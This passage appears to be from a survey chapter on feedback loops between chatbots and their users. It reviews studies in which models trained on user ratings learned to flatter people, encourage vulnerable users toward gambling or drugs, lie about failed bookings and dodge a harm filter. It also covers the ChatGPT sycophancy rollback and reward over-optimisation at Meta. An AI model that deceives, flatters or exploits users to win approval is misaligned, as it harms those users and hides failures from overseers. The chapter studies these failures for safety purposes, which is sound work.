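1. The generator produces *K* outputs, and a user picks one. Each possible output *x* has a feature vector φ(*x*) of length 1, which might encode its topic or style. The vector *w*ₜ holds the users' current preferences, and it is the part of the user state θ that changes here. The reward of an output is *r*ₜ(*x*) = *w*ₜ · φ(*x*), which is high when its features match those preferences. The chance that the user picks an output is proportional to *e* raised to the power τ*r*ₜ(*x*). This is the Luce rule, a standard model of choice, and a larger τ makes users choose more sharply.
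2. The company retrains the generator on the picks. It may mix in reference data, which come from outside the loop: the model did not produce them and its users did not select them. The share of synthetic data in the mixture is η, so η = 1 means no reference data. Let *p*ₜ(*x*) be the share of the generator's output that consists of *x*. When *K* is large, the next share is

*p*ₜ₊₁(*x*) = (1 − η)*p*ref(*x*) + η*p*ₜ(*x*)*e*^(τ*r*ₜ(*x*)) / *Z*ₜ,

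where *p*ref(*x*) is the share of *x* in the reference data and *Z*ₜ is the average of *e*^(τ*r*ₜ) over the current output.

3. The users' preferences move a fraction β of the way towards the average features of the new output: *w*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − β)*w*ₜ + β × (average φ under *p*ₜ₊₁).

No step optimises for future effects or rewards the generator for influencing users. Without reference data, however, any output can become the only one the generator produces. If the generator produces only output *x* and users' preferences match its features exactly, users have nothing else to pick and exposure to *x* doesn't change their preferences. A system with *n* possible outputs therefore has *n* such single-output equilibria. Wei and colleagues prove that the system converges to one of them if that output already dominates and users' preferences are already close to its features, provided that no other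 output has identical features.

Suppose there are two items with orthogonal features, meaning that liking one doesn't predict liking the other. Let *K* be large, τ = 1 and β = 0.2. Both items start with half the output, and users favour the first by a reward gap of 0.1. The first round multiplies the odds of the first item by *e*^0.1, or 1.105, so its share rises to 0.525. The gap becomes 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × (0.525 − 0.475) = 0.090. The later rounds in the table use the same arithmetic, and the last column holds the gap at 0.1 for comparison.

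| Round | First item's share, moving preferences | Preference gap | First item's share, fixed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.525 | 0.090 | 0.525 |
| 2 | 0.547 | 0.091 | 0.550 |
| 3 | 0.570 | 0.101 | 0.574 |
| 5 | 0.622 | 0.144 | 0.622 |
| 10 | 0.838 | 0.401 | 0.731 |
| 15 | 0.988 | 0.745 | 0.818 |

The generator concentrates on one item whether users' preferences are fixed or changing. Changing preferences slow this slightly at first, because the output is still balanced and makes users more indifferent between the items. Once that item clearly leads, exposure strengthens users' preference for it and the concentration speeds up.

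The two cases differ more in what users think of the result. Suppose users rate each output by its reward, starting at 0.55 for the first item and 0.45 for the second, so that the average rating is 0.50. By round 15, the average has risen to 0.53 with fixed preferences and to 0.86 with changing ones. But the original users would have rated the second generator's round-15 output only 0.55 on average. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the change in users' preferences, and users don't object to the loss of variety because they now agree with the generator.

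When preferences shift, a different item can also win. If the first item starts with only 10% of the output, the same gap of 0.1 in its favour becomes a gap of 0.076 against it after one round, because users mostly see its rival, and the rival then takes over. With fixed preferences, the item users originally preferred would eventually win, however rare it was at the start.

### Reference data as a stabiliser

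Reference data pull the output back towards the same mixture in every round. Wei and colleagues prove that with enough reference data, the system has a single equilibrium, which it reaches from any starting point. The guarantee holds if η(*L*ₚ + 2*L*_w) < 1, where *L*ₚ = 2*e*^(2τ)(2 + *e*^(2τ)) is an upper bound on how strongly a change in the output can affect the next round's picks, and *L*_w = 2τ*e*^(4τ) is the same bound for a change in preferences.

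This condition is much stricter than the two-item case needs. At τ = 1, it requires more than 99.7% of the training data to be reference data. With two items and reference data split evenly between them, a third of the mixture is enough to make an even split the only equilibrium. When reference data make up half the mixture, the first item's share peaks just below 52% and then returns to 50%. When they make up only a fifth, neither item disappears, but the first item's share of the output settles at either about 81% or about 19%, depending on the starting point.

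Even when the outcome is stable, whoever chooses the reference data helps to choose what users will come to like. At equilibrium, users' preferences match the average features of the output, which depends on the reference data. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use the same method to filter out particular content. The reference data must also stay outside the loop, which is hard to ensure if they include recent writing by people who use the model.

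### Tests with image and text generators

Wei and colleagues tested the theory on real generators with simulated users. The main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small images in ten classes such as aeroplanes, cats and frogs. In each of 20 rounds, the generator produced 10,000 images, and the researchers selected 5,000 of them using the Luce rule and fine-tuned the generator on the resulting mixture. They set τ to 5 and β to 0.01.

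When the simulated users initially preferred aeroplanes and the training data included no reference images, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to more than 95%. When they initially preferred cats, cats came to dominate. With 90% reference images, both runs stayed close to an even mixture of classes. With 50% reference images, the share of aeroplanes levelled off at around half. Reference images had this stabilising effect even though the proof's guarantee covers none of these mixtures. At τ = 5, it would allow only about one synthetic example in ten billion.

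A second type of image generator concentrated on aeroplanes more slowly, reaching 58–59% after ten rounds in each of three runs. The team also fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on AG News, a collection of 127,600 news texts in four categories. Without reference data, an initial preference for sports pushed the share of sports texts above 90% within ten rounds. However, GPT-2 produced the categories in unequal shares even when it trained only on real texts split equally among them.

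Carefully chosen reference data can protect rare classes more cheaply. The researchers wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to keep at least 8% of the output, and assigned higher collection costs to these classes. An even mixture of reference images, making up half the training data, cost 41,000 units and left all four below 8%. A mixture almost entirely of those four classes made up only a third of the training data, cost about 44,000 units and kept each above 8%.

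These experiments are better evidence of concentration than of changing tastes. The simulated users started with a full preference for aeroplanes and none for anything else, so they did not need to be persuaded, and with β at 0.01 that preference could not fall by more than about 18% in 20 rounds. When the researchers raised β to 0.3, the early mixture of images first weakened the preference for aeroplanes, and the growing number of aeroplanes later restored it. The researchers ran most settings only once, and the "users" were a formula applied to a classifier's output.

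### Boredom and backlash

Wei and colleagues simplify their model by assuming that one preference vector represents the whole population, that users never leave, and that only the generator's output changes what they like. Their most important assumption is that seeing more of something always makes users like it more. The paper considers two other ways users might respond, but in both, preferences still move towards the output, only at a different speed.

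Boredom would make the output push preferences away from the leading item instead of towards it. Suppose that in the two-item case the new preference gap each round is still 0.8 times the old one, but now minus 0.2 times the first item's lead in share. The first item's share then peaks at about 55% in round 4, swings back and settles at one half without any reference data. Many real tastes probably combine both responses. A listener may grow fonder of a song over its first ten plays and be sick of it by the fiftieth, so a model fitted to the early plays would wrongly predict that the song comes to dominate.

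Backlash depends on both how much people see of the system and what they think of it. Trivedi and colleagues argue that people adapt to the systems around them and resist, circumvent or abandon arrangements they no longer consider legitimate, but they do not measure how often this happens. If users react strongly against whatever the latest version promotes, retraining may never settle, as in the example where the model alternates between 0 and 1. If dissatisfied users leave, as in Krueger and colleagues' simulation of news readers, the remaining picks come from people who already like what the generator makes.

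## Experiments that train language models on simulated user ratings

By 2024, Williams and colleagues had trained a chatbot on ratings from simulated users played by other language models. Unlike the formulas used as simulated users in the previous section, these users held conversations. The paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. They mainly studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already been through safety training. At the start, it behaved well in almost all of the test conversations.

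### Four kinds of conversation

The researchers built four environments, each a type of conversation in which they expected ratings to reward bad behaviour.

| Environment | The user's situation | What earns a high rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | Feels tempted by gambling, theft, drugs or something similar | Support for giving in | To encourage the user, sometimes with practical tips |
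| Booking-assistance | Wants a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking tool fails out of sight | No mention of an error | To claim success, talk the user out of booking, or carry on as if nothing had failed |
| Action-advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | A reply that feels good; users who go ahead enjoy it and may rate later replies higher | To leave out the risks, so that more users go ahead |
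| Political-questions | Asks a question that reveals a political view | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote about 128,000 starting situations, and no training run used the same one twice. In therapy-talk, the chatbot also received notes on the user's history and character traits, as if from earlier sessions. Conversations in therapy-talk and political-questions had one reply, and those in the other two environments had two.

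A separate copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rated each reply on a scale of 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. In action-advice its ratings were too unrealistic, so GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rated the replies instead. The rater's instructions described the user's tastes. For example, they described one group of overspenders in therapy-talk as wanting the chatbot to affirm the decision to overspend.

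### Training on thumbs up and thumbs down

After each round of conversations, Williams and colleagues labelled the highest-rated sixteenth as thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs down, and trained only on these two groups. This imitates users who press a button only when a reply is unusually good or bad. They had tried asking the rater to give a thumbs up or down only occasionally, but language models followed that instruction poorly.

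The training method was Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which accepts unpaired labels. It makes the model more likely to give replies like those rated thumbs up and less likely to give replies like those rated thumbs down, while limiting how far the model moves from its starting point. The new model then held the next round of conversations, and this repeated until ratings stopped rising.

In the first set of experiments, every user was gameable, meaning a chatbot could win their approval through harmful behaviour. The harmful behaviours in the table appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. This surprised the researchers, because under KTO new behaviour arises only through random variation in the model's replies, and the best-rated replies often went against its safety training. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking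 of taking medicines from work to sell. The trained model called her plan clever and told her how to do it unnoticed.

In the booking experiment, the chatbot's instructions included the fact that users would not know of an error unless it told them, which comes close to suggesting that it hide errors. But the model had the same instructions before training and was mostly honest, so training on the ratings caused the change. Some of the behaviour also carried over to other settings. A model trained only on action-advice consistently lied about bookings too.

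The results did not depend on one model or one algorithm. Harmful behaviour also rose sharply in Google's Gemma-2 models, including the largest, which has 27 billion parameters. A simpler algorithm that trains only on the best-rated conversations gave similar results, though more slowly and less reliably.

### Singling out vulnerable users

Not everyone who talks to a therapy chatbot wants encouragement to gamble, so Williams and colleagues mixed gameable users with others. The gameable users' raters were told to prefer a chatbot that encouraged gambling, while the other users' raters were told to prefer one that advised against it. The notes on each user described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

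Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the gameable share fell.

An invented example shows why selective behaviour raises ratings and why it is hard to notice. Suppose gameable users rate encouragement 9 and frank advice 3, while other users rate encouragement 2 and frank advice 8. If 2% of users are gameable, frank advice for everyone averages 7.90, encouragement for everyone averages 2.14, and encouraging only the gameable users averages 8.02. An engineer watching the average would see a rise of only 0.12 over frank advice for everyone. But training works on individual conversations, and encouragement scores six points higher than frank advice in conversations with gameable users.

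The word "gullible" might have made it too obvious which users could be exploited, so Williams and colleagues tried other cues, this time with half the users gameable. In one version, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The model learned to exploit the users who liked red, and it did so faster than when the notes called gameable users gullible. They suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful at first.

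In another version, the two groups had identical notes and opening messages, so the model could tell them apart only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% with the others. A chatbot that remembers its users, or talks to them for long enough, could therefore identify vulnerable users without anyone labelling them.

The researchers also asked a model trained with 10% gameable users to write out its reasoning before each reply, which it had never done in training. The reasoning nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one extreme test, the notes stated that thousands of doctors were certain methamphetamine would kill the user. The model still recommended the drug in 19 of 20 samples, and in one of them it reasoned that the doctors were wrong.

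In rare cases, the model's reasoning explicitly described exploiting the user's dependence. This is weak evidence of an intention to manipulate, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, and the model was repeatedly instructed to justify itself. But the reasoning does show that asking a model to think first is a poor safeguard once training has rewarded the harmful answer.

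### Why standard tests missed the problem

Williams and colleagues tested the trained models on two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity. One sycophancy test checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests another answer. The other checks whether it praises a poem or an argument more if the user likes it. In the toxicity test, the model completes unfinished sentences.

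Training often left test scores unchanged, even when all the simulated users were gameable. The therapy model trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as before training. The tests do not resemble a conversation with a dependent user who wants to gamble, so they lack the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour. A developer could look for this behaviour in the kinds of conversation used in training, but an outside auditor usually does not have access to them.

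### Two remedies that fell short

The researchers tried to remedy this by continuing safety training, mixing examples from two public safety datasets into every round. In some runs, these examples made up 75% of the training data. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour but improved scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests. In therapy-talk, the model looked safer but kept encouraging vulnerable users.

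The other remedy was to use GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations before training, so that a thumbs up for bad advice would not count. The researchers tried a short general instruction, a long list of principles and a five-point scale of harm with a strict cut-off. They also tried training on the removed conversations as examples of bad behaviour instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was consistently best, and the benefits of the better ones did not add up when they were combined.

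The filter failed in two ways. In the booking-assistance task, it stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The filter missed much of this, even though its input included the failed booking and its instructions classed hiding an error as deceptive. The behaviour may also be harder for users to discover than a lie, because users who decide not to book won't be expecting a ticket.

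In therapy-talk and political-questions, the filter removed most of the harmful conversations, as intended. The model still became harmful, although it had trained only on borderline conversations that the filter classed as harmless. A likely explanation is that slightly more encouraging replies had earned better ratings in those conversations, and that the model extended the pattern beyond its examples. If so, deleting the worst conversations is not enough, because the remaining ratings still favour more encouraging replies. Some later methods change the training objective itself.

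### Exploitation without lasting change

The models exploited gameable users, but the environments could not show lasting change in any user. In therapy-talk and political-questions, the rater's instructions fixed what the user wanted before the chatbot wrote its only reply, so the reply could not change her preferences. In the booking environment, the user ends up with a false belief about her ticket but judges the reply by the same standards as before.

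Action-advice comes closest to an influence incentive. After the chatbot replies, a model estimates how likely the user is to go ahead with the harmful action, and a random draw with that probability decides whether she does. If she does, she has a good experience and may rate the next reply more highly. The chatbot therefore gains by changing what she does and how she feels. However, the researchers wrote this effect into the simulation, and they call it unrealistic. The effect lasts only for the rest of a two-reply conversation, and no user comes back in a later round.

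Williams and colleagues chose the term "feedback gaming" for this reason. They considered the older term "feedback tampering" better suited to deeper and more lasting effects, such as a change in someone's values. They also tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harm was not much greater than with one or two steps. Their experiments therefore leave open whether a language model would learn the slower strategy of changing users to gain their approval later.

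### Are simulated users too easy to game?

The main objection to these results is that real people may be harder to game than simulated users. In therapy-talk, the researchers instructed some simulated users to be gameable, so the experiment shows what training does if some people reward bad advice but doesn't measure how many people would. Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority is enough and that such a minority plausibly exists.

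Their reply gives good reason to doubt that a sensible majority will protect everyone else. If a service collected a million ratings a day, a 2% minority would supply 20,000 of them. The reply is less convincing about how consistent that minority is. A simulated gameable user reliably prefers encouragement, whereas a real one might welcome it one day and resent it the next. This inconsistency would slow the learning, although enough data could average it out. The simulation may also understate the problem in one respect, because its other users actively prefer frank advice. If most real users were indifferent, training would do less to confine the behaviour to vulnerable users.

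Later studies confirm that simulated users differ from people, but not all the differences support the objection. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 language-model simulators on customer-service tasks and found that the simulators gave uniformly more positive feedback. A bias that raised every rating equally would not have affected the experiments above, because the same conversations would still have been in the top and bottom sixteenths. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that tests with simulated users underestimate an AI agent's success rate with American participants on the hardest tasks and overestimate it on moderately difficult ones. Neither study measured whether simulated users are more willing than people to reward manipulation.

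Williams and colleagues simulated users because repeated deployment to real ones would have been costly and, with conversations like these, ethically doubtful. *CharacterFlywheel* provides some evidence from a live product, whose developers judged models of user signals too easy to exploit to use directly for reinforcement learning.

### Newer models and ordinary audiences

Llama-3 and Gemma-2 were released in 2024 and were far less capable than the leading systems of 2026. The researchers expected stronger training methods to make manipulation more effective. Later studies used newer but small models, so they have not tested this expectation on anything close to a leading system.

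*LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) used a very similar design. GPT-4o-mini played the users and Llama-3.1-8B the chatbot in 50 therapy scenarios, and the chatbot was then trained with KTO on the best- and worst-rated conversations. The experiment varied the share of users with biased preferences and tested the resulting models on general honesty tests instead of more therapy conversations. The paper treats the dishonesty it found as emergent misalignment, meaning bad behaviour that spreads beyond what a model was trained on.

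In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B write sales pitches, election messages and social-media posts. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 varied characters, none designed to be especially gameable, who chose between two messages at a time. The researchers trained each model on the messages the majority preferred and, in the version shown here, also on predicting the audience's reasons. GPT-4o then checked the messages for problems.

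| Share of messages with the problem | Qwen, before → after | Llama, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Populist rhetoric in election messages | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Disinformation in election messages | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

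Most of these changes are small in absolute terms and much milder than those produced by training on gameable users, but they still weaken the objection that the harm comes entirely from instructions to reward it. In the exception, Llama's posts won over more of the audience after training while containing less disinformation, which shows that approval and honesty can rise together. Qwen's sales pitches gained only about half a percentage point against the untrained model's, so the extra misrepresentation is unlikely to have won it many customers.

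El and Zou also showed Llama's product descriptions to people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. The gain in appeal carried over from simulated to real audiences. However, participants chose between whole descriptions, so the result doesn't show that false claims persuaded them. The share of false claims also doesn't separate deception from hallucination, in which a model makes things up by mistake. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) draws this distinction in its own analysis of fabricated claims.

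### When users thank a model for failing

Feedback can also mislead a model that has no manipulative strategy. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studied Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters that retrained every night on the day's apparently successful work. In one experiment, the models served as customer-service agents, changing bookings and orders in a database that the customer could not see. Gemini 3 Flash played the customers and was not instructed to reward failure. A separate model, fixed throughout the experiment, read each customer's closing reaction and accepted the conversation for training only if the reaction was clearly positive.

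This reader understood the customers correctly, but in 80% of the conversations it accepted, the agent had failed and the customer had sincerely thanked it anyway. After 30 days, the larger model's average success rate on held-out tasks across three runs had fallen from 23% to 4%. Versions trained only on true successes also fell, from 23% to 13%, so part of the decline had another cause. With so few runs, the gap between 4% and 13% could be due to chance. The difference was clear on airline tasks, where the versions trained on true successes all ended at 35% and those trained on customers' thanks averaged 2%.

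In Williams and colleagues' experiment, models learned to lie about failed bookings because training rewarded responses that hid the error. Kongsilp's agents mostly became incompetent because they learned to imitate conversations in which the task had failed. In both experiments, the simulated users reacted honestly to what they could see.

Users' politeness distorted the feedback even when they knew the outcome. In a simulated online shop, an earlier version of the reader mistook warm thanks for trying for approval. Three of five runs collapsed after the first night's training, in which each had learned from one to three failures that were counted as approved. A stricter version first checked whether the shopper had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of the five runs that used it stayed close to a model trained on true outcomes. By day 60, those four had fallen to between 9 and 22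 points out of 100, against about 62 for models trained on true outcomes. Few of their lessons were failures, but they had only about two lessons a day, and Kongsilp leaves the cause of the decline open.

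## What user ratings did in deployed chatbots

Experiments with simulated users can't show how often real people reward bad answers, or whether a company would notice. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have each published evidence on this from widely used chatbots. OpenAI added users' ratings to ChatGPT's training and withdrew the resulting model within days. Meta studied its users' reactions as a training signal and decided against optimising for them directly. Anthropic compared its users' ratings with what happened in the rated conversations.

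### An update that users liked in testing

In April 2025, ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI updated every few months. For each update, engineers test many small changes to the training separately and then combine them. The combined training includes reinforcement learning with several reward signals. Some measure whether an answer is correct or safe, and others measure whether users like it. The weights given to these signals determine which answers the model learns to prefer.

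The April update changed how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, and it added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says each change had looked beneficial by itself. The company believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thinks the ratings probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

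An invented example shows how testing each change separately can miss this. Suppose a frank answer scores 8 on the primary signal and 5 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 8. If the first change adds the thumbs signal at 30% of the total, the frank answer still wins by 7.1 to 6.6. If a second change raises the flattering answer's primary score to 7, that change alone also leaves the frank answer ahead, by 8 to 7. The flattering answer wins only when both changes are made, by 7.3 to 7.1.

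In OpenAI's tests before release, the combined model generally did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but their concerns were more about tone and style than sycophancy. Although OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o, none of its pre-release evaluations measured it. The company released the model because of the users' positive response, and later called this the wrong decision.

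The A/B test was a weak check on the new reward signal because OpenAI's A/B tests also count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with usage and users' choices between two answers. If flattery earns more thumbs-up ratings, it raises the reward in training and improves the test result. The expert testers' doubts were the only evidence against release that did not depend on users' approval.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

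This was most likely a gamed signal. Flattery drew approval from people who already liked it, and the A/B test and four days of release gave the model little time to change their standards. The quick reversal also suggests that many users had not come to expect flattery. But the evidence that thumbs ratings were responsible is OpenAI's own early assessment. Neither of its statements compares the update with an otherwise identical model trained without those ratings, so how much they contributed is unknown. OpenAI also said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

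It is also unclear why the test users liked a model that OpenAI withdrew so soon afterwards. People may enjoy a flattering answer when they rate it and tire of flattery after a few days. Or the people who complained may not have been typical of those who rated answers. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, favours the first explanation. In it, the company admits it focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time.

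In that statement, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help if people tire of flattery, just as counting later clicks discourages clickbait. But in Carroll and colleagues' model, a longer horizon can also reward a system for changing its users, and a user who had come to depend on flattery would count as satisfied under OpenAI's measure.

The second statement concentrated on checks before release. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, invite interested users to try some models early, and treat problems such as deception and personality as reasons to block a release even when A/B tests looked good. These checks would make gamed ratings less likely to lead to the release of a bad model, but OpenAI did not promise to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it described user feedback as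 critical to its decisions.

### A reward model that stopped predicting engagement

Meta's developers set out to increase engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* describes 15 versions of a chatbot that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta first released the chatbot to the public in July 2024, with the seventh version, and ran a seven-day A/B test on each of the eight later versions. The tests measured engagement breadth, which is how regularly people used the chatbot during the week, and engagement depth, which is how much those who used it engaged with it.

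The team couldn't train directly on a week's engagement, so it used reward models as a proxy. It trained the main one on the choices of paid annotators, who picked the more engaging of two answers. Before each release, the team measured the new version's win rate, which is how often the reward model scored its answers higher than the previous version's. The team calculated separate win rates for conversations with the public and for internal conversations, in which specialists and contractors tried out the chatbot.

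| Version | Win rate, public conversations | Win rate, internal conversations | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.4% | +3.5% |
| 9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.7% | +1.4% |
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
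| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

Version 12 had the highest win rate on public conversations but the worst result with the public. Breadth hardly changed, and depth fell by 2.9% (±2.7 points), so the fall may have been very small. The reward model had predicted a large improvement.

Meta's explanation is that the reward model was over-optimised. A reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those it was trained on. As training pushes the policy towards higher scores, it starts producing unfamiliar answers, some of which score highly only because of errors in the reward model. On the internal conversations, the same reward modelling approach scored the old version higher, which was a warning sign.

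The team then adopted a rule that win rates should stay below 65%, and ideally at around 60%. The table gives little support for that exact limit. Versions 11 and 14 both exceeded it on public conversations and were among the most successful, although *CharacterFlywheel* states that versions 13 to 15 all kept to the rule. The gap between the two win rates distinguishes the failed release more clearly, since it was 27 points for version 12 and less than 11 for every other version. However, with only one failure in eight releases, neither the limit nor the gap has been tested much.

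Annotators supplied the training data for version 12's main reward model, so it is unclear whether users' ratings were to blame for the failure. They may have played some part, because the team cites the failure as one reason for not training directly on users' reactions. Users' behaviour in the A/B test revealed the reward model's mistake, whereas in OpenAI's A/B test users' approval had hidden the problem.

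The successful versions are harder to interpret. Version 13 raised engagement depth by 19.4%, perhaps because its conversations were better, or perhaps because it kept people talking when they would rather have stopped. Meta screened its models for safety and tracked faults such as unnecessary refusals, but it did not report whether people were better off for using the chatbot. Between versions 1 and 8, the share of answers with a positive tone rose from 47% to 63%, which could reflect more warmth or more flattery.

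### Four biases in thumbs data

Meta's team also trained models to predict five user reactions: continuing the conversation within ten minutes, a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and a written comment. In a small study, the models for continuing and for thumbs-up largely matched the annotator-trained reward model on which versions of the chatbot were better. The team still judged the user-reaction models unsuitable as direct targets for reinforcement learning, because they had four biases that a policy could exploit.

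The first is delayed feedback. Users tend to ignore a clarifying question and react to the concrete answer that follows it, so the thumbs-up model favours long answers over questions. An adviser that first asked what the brother had said would get no credit for asking, even if its advice was good because of the question.

The second is what the team calls ending bias. People often leave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is thanking them or wishing them good night, so a model trained on these reactions learns to associate approval with such pleasantries. *CharacterFlywheel* compares the result to ChatGPT's sycophancy, though the cause can be different. A user may give a thumbs-up for an hour of good conversation without caring about the farewell. The training data still attaches her approval to the farewell, so flattery can earn a higher predicted score even if no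 user likes it.

The third bias arises because the ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between uses of the chatbot, such as romantic role-play and image generation. Suppose 90% of reactions to role-play and 50% of reactions to images are positive, and each use makes up half the data. A model that predicted a thumbs-up for all role-play and guessed at random for images would be right 70% of the time without judging the quality of any answer. It would look fairly accurate but be of little use for teaching the chatbot to role-play or draw better.

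The fourth bias is carry-over from earlier turns. The models overweight signs that the user was already satisfied before the latest answer, so a good joke earlier in the conversation can raise the score of a dull reply. The user's mood is part of θ in the notation used earlier, so this bias involves a real though brief change in the user.

A chatbot trained on whole conversations could learn to exploit the fourth bias by putting people in a good mood before giving them poor answers. Meta's training offered little reward for this because it fixed the earlier part of each conversation and scored only the last reply. A chatbot that behaved this way could still do better in the A/B tests, which compared a whole week of behaviour. The tests could therefore act as an outer loop like the one in Krueger and colleagues' experiments.

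In the end, the team used only the reward models for continuing and thumbs-up, and only to help rank candidate answers. It left out the heart reaction, which *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* also warns against using alone. The chatbot writes several answers to the same message, the reward models score them, and the best one becomes a training example if its score is high enough. This still rewards whatever users approve of, biases included. But ranking can only choose among answers that existing models write, whereas reinforcement learning keeps pushing the chatbot towards higher-scoring answers.

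The four biases are faults in the signal, and a policy could exploit them without necessarily having a lasting effect on users. Some unwanted habits did not come from the reward. Meta's team removed every emoji from the text that its reward model saw, so emojis could not affect its scores. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chatbot was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. Without knowing the cause, an engineer could have mistaken the rise for evidence that users liked emojis.

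### How Claude's users rated risky conversations

The Meta and OpenAI cases concern the effects of training. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) instead studied what kind of behaviour users' ratings would reward in Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Claude could distort a user's beliefs, for example, by confirming her suspicion that her neighbours are spying on her. It could distort her value judgments by declaring that her partner is toxic and she should leave him. It could distort her actions by writing a message to her sister that she sends unchanged, although it doesn't express what she wants to say.

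The researchers first measured how common these risks were in 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Another Claude model graded each relevant conversation from "none" to "severe", so no researcher had to read it. According to Anthropic, about 1 conversation in 1,300 carried a severe risk of distorting beliefs, 1 in 2,100 of distorting value judgments, and 1 in 6,000 of distorting actions. Moderate or severe risks of any kind were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%.

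The ratings came from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations, held between late 2024 and late 2025, in which the user pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers compared the share of thumbs-up ratings in each risky group with the share in the whole sample. They also looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message.

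| What the conversation could distort | Rating where there was a moderate or severe risk | Rating where there were signs of actual distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgments | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | Above average | Well below average |

People therefore tended to approve of conversations that put their judgment at risk. The pattern held across subjects, so it did not arise simply because people rate conversations about relationships more generously than those about code. Training a model to maximise these ratings might push it towards such conversations. The study does not show that Anthropic has trained a model this way or that ratings caused the behaviour it found.

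Part of the pattern in the last column comes from how the researchers detected harm, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that users correct their ratings once they recognise harm. The signs of distorted actions and value judgments often included expressions of regret, and a user who regrets following Claude's advice is unlikely to give it a thumbs-up. Someone who sent a damaging message and never mentioned it again would not appear in that group. The signs of distorted beliefs included remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", so for that group the method tends to select grateful users.

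The result for beliefs still shows why approval cannot reveal this kind of error. Unlike a user who regrets a message, a user who has come to believe in a conspiracy doesn't know that something went wrong. She thinks Claude helped her discover the conspiracy, and she will rate the conversation favourably. Most of the people who showed signs of distorted beliefs expressed continued belief rather than regret.

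Of the three cases, this one also comes closest to showing that a user changed. If Claude convinced her, her beliefs, which are part of θ, changed before she gave her rating. But many users arrived with a suspicion and asked Claude to confirm it. Claude most often put beliefs at risk by agreeing with what a user already thought, and only rarely by inventing something. To tell whether she gave a high rating because she had changed or because she had always wanted agreement, we would need to know what she believed beforehand and how she would have rated a sceptical answer.

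Three features of the data limit all these comparisons. People choose whether to leave a rating, and Anthropic expects them to do so mainly when a conversation is notably good or bad. A rating applies to the whole conversation, so a user might rate it highly for forty useful replies despite disliking the one that the researchers flagged. The data also do not show how the same person would have rated a different answer, so a high rating for a risky conversation does not mean that the user would have rated a safer one lower.

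### When following orders is good service

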